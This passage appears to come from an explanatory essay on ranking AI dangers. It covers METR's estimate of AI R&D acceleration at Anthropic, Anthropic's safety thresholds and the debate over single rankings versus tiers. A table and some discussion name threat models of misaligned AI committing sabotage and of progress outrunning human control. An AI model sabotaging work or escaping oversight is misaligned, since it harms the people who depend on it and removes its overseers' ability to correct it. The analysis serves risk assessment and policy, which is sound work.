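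The best evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

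METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

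*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's researchers as confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. In the invented example, a pace of 1.3, near the low end of what METR considered plausible, would add about $10 billion to the expected loss, and a pace of 3 would add about $34 billion. This range assumes all dangerous capabilities speed up equally, but METR measured well-specified tasks, and skill at these may not help much with the laboratory work of making a virus.

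Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers to double the overall pace. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving by more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important:

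rate of improvement in methods ∝ work^½ · experiments^½

With the same computing power for experiments, making research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raises this multiple to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up at about 12.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent on work were 0.7 instead of 0.5, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times as much work rather than 6.3. The staff's estimates add only a little support. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report for the survey's small sample and wording, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

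Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, in which case a simple extrapolation would put superintelligence within a year. Few other dates on a ten-year list would still hold, so a ranking that includes automated research needs at least two versions, one with compounding and one without.

### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for automated research that Anthropic can meet in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

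Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it is 81-fold. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough to double the rate, because progress also depends on other things.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a financial filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment is about a single model and the filing is about a trend.

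Using expectations makes sense for this capability because benchmarks measure models that researchers have already built. By the time the scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But expectations are hard for outsiders to check. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration or name the future models behind it.

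The earlier evidence was already close to the threshold. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the same report. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company had crossed its threshold by July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, so meeting the threshold is a warning about what may come next, not evidence that the current models are dangerous.

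In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. The signatories warn that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

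The signatories see evidence that outsiders don't, but their statement is not a forecast, and someone who saw only a 10% chance of runaway progress could reasonably sign it. The signatories ask for the means to slow down, which is easier to support than an immediate slowdown. Their employers could gain from seeming to have very powerful technology, though asking a government for tools to restrain that technology would be an unusual way to promote it. The statement is good evidence that senior people in the industry consider automated research a distinct danger, but weak evidence of how likely that danger is.

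### Company thresholds as rankings

Companies have to decide which capabilities call for protection first, and they record those decisions in their safety thresholds. Anthropic's policy lists these four, along with the protection it recommends for the whole industry.

| Capability | Standard for meeting the threshold | What the protection should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use them | Misuse by individuals and fairly small teams |
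| New chemical and biological weapons | AI can replace scarce, world-leading specialists | Misuse by well-funded teams |
| Misaligned AI in important settings | AI could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Sabotage by the AI itself |
| Automated research | AI replaces the research staff or doubles the pace of progress | Misuse by leading states or company insiders, and harm by the AI itself |

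The protections in Anthropic's table become more demanding and are strictest for automated research, although Anthropic doesn't present the table as a ranking. For automated research, it recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing the company's models. Its reason matches the argument from the formula, that faster AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly.

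A threshold is easier to use than an expected loss because nobody has to estimate when the capability will arrive. A company tests for the capability and adds protections when the test is positive. But a threshold turns a gradual change into a yes or no. It also gives a date of arrival without an estimate of how likely harm is afterwards.

Anthropic also promises less than it recommends to the industry. At the automated-research threshold, it plans to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, run ambitious security projects and test its models' behaviour systematically. It says it can't commit alone to the stronger industry-wide measures, because a company that stopped to build protections could lose ground to less careful rivals. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI says being honest about these constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep, but warns that other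 companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments and that the system still relies largely on self-reporting.

Companies can also change which capabilities they list. Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in April 2026, though it described the change as a clarification, and OpenAI dropped persuasion from its categories. The four capabilities in the table don't include cyberattacks, although weapons and cyberattacks were the Delphi panel's most common concern. Anthropic says it deals with some other risks through separate policies, but its thresholds alone leave out several dangerous capabilities that experts rank highly.

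### One list, several lists or tiers

One objection to a single ranking is that the result depends on how the author divides the dangers. Splitting the $36 billion for power networks into attacks by states and attacks by criminals, at $18 billion each, would put both below the virus, even though the dangers themselves haven't changed. Keeping the original category on the list as well would count the same losses twice. Automated research is even harder to place, because its score in the formula consists entirely of changes to the other scores.

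A ranking of separate dangers also leaves out the links between them. Stolen model weights could make both hacking and virus-making more dangerous, so better security at AI companies would reduce both risks, but the ranking doesn't show the value of that shared protection. One disaster can also make another worse, for example if false information undermines the response to an epidemic.

The most practical objection is that the largest danger may not be the best one to work on. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO 31000, that recommends ranking risks by likelihood and impact and then dividing the effort in proportion to expected harm. In the invented example, the virus would get the smallest share, although safeguards against it would prevent the most harm. A better measure is

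value of a measure = (expected loss before − expected loss after) / cost

The UCL team similarly suggested in 2020 that the most promising targets were crimes that would do great harm but were fairly easy to stop. To find them, it plotted each crime's harm against the difficulty of stopping it.

Supporters of rankings reply that money and attention are limited, so people will rank the dangers whether or not they publish the result. Without an explicit list, the order will depend on which danger was last in the news or which department has the most influence. A published ranking at least lets others criticise its assumptions. Saeri and colleagues also cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that organisations must choose among risks because their resources are finite.

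A ranking that combines arrival dates and risk ratings is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate first, but a budget should depend on what each measure would achieve. Different users also need different lists. A bank can do a lot about impersonation but almost nothing about viruses, and the opposite is true of a health ministry.

Grouping capabilities into tiers avoids much of the false precision. If each of the three numbers in the formula is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, then an expected loss is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2^√3), and the ratio between two expected losses by a factor of about 5.5 (2^√6). As a rough rule, capabilities whose expected losses differ by less than a factor of 5.5 belong in the same tier.

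By this rule, the three capabilities in the original example share a tier, since $40 billion is only a third more than $30 billion. With the trillion-dollar threshold, the virus and the power networks share the top tier and impersonation falls below them. After mitigation, the virus drops to a lower tier and the other two stay together. Moving the virus's date by three years, which changed the order of the list, doesn't change the tiers.

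Capabilities near a boundary can still move between tiers for trivial reasons. Publishing the range for each capability shows which ones could move. It also helps to keep automated research outside the tiers and score every other capability twice, once assuming faster progress and once without that assumption.

Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend planning for scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, instead of relying on exact probabilities. They would also set triggers in advance for reconsidering the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. This approach suits a field where forecasts go out of date within months. But a government can't prepare fully for every plausible scenario, so it still has to choose which plans to fund first.
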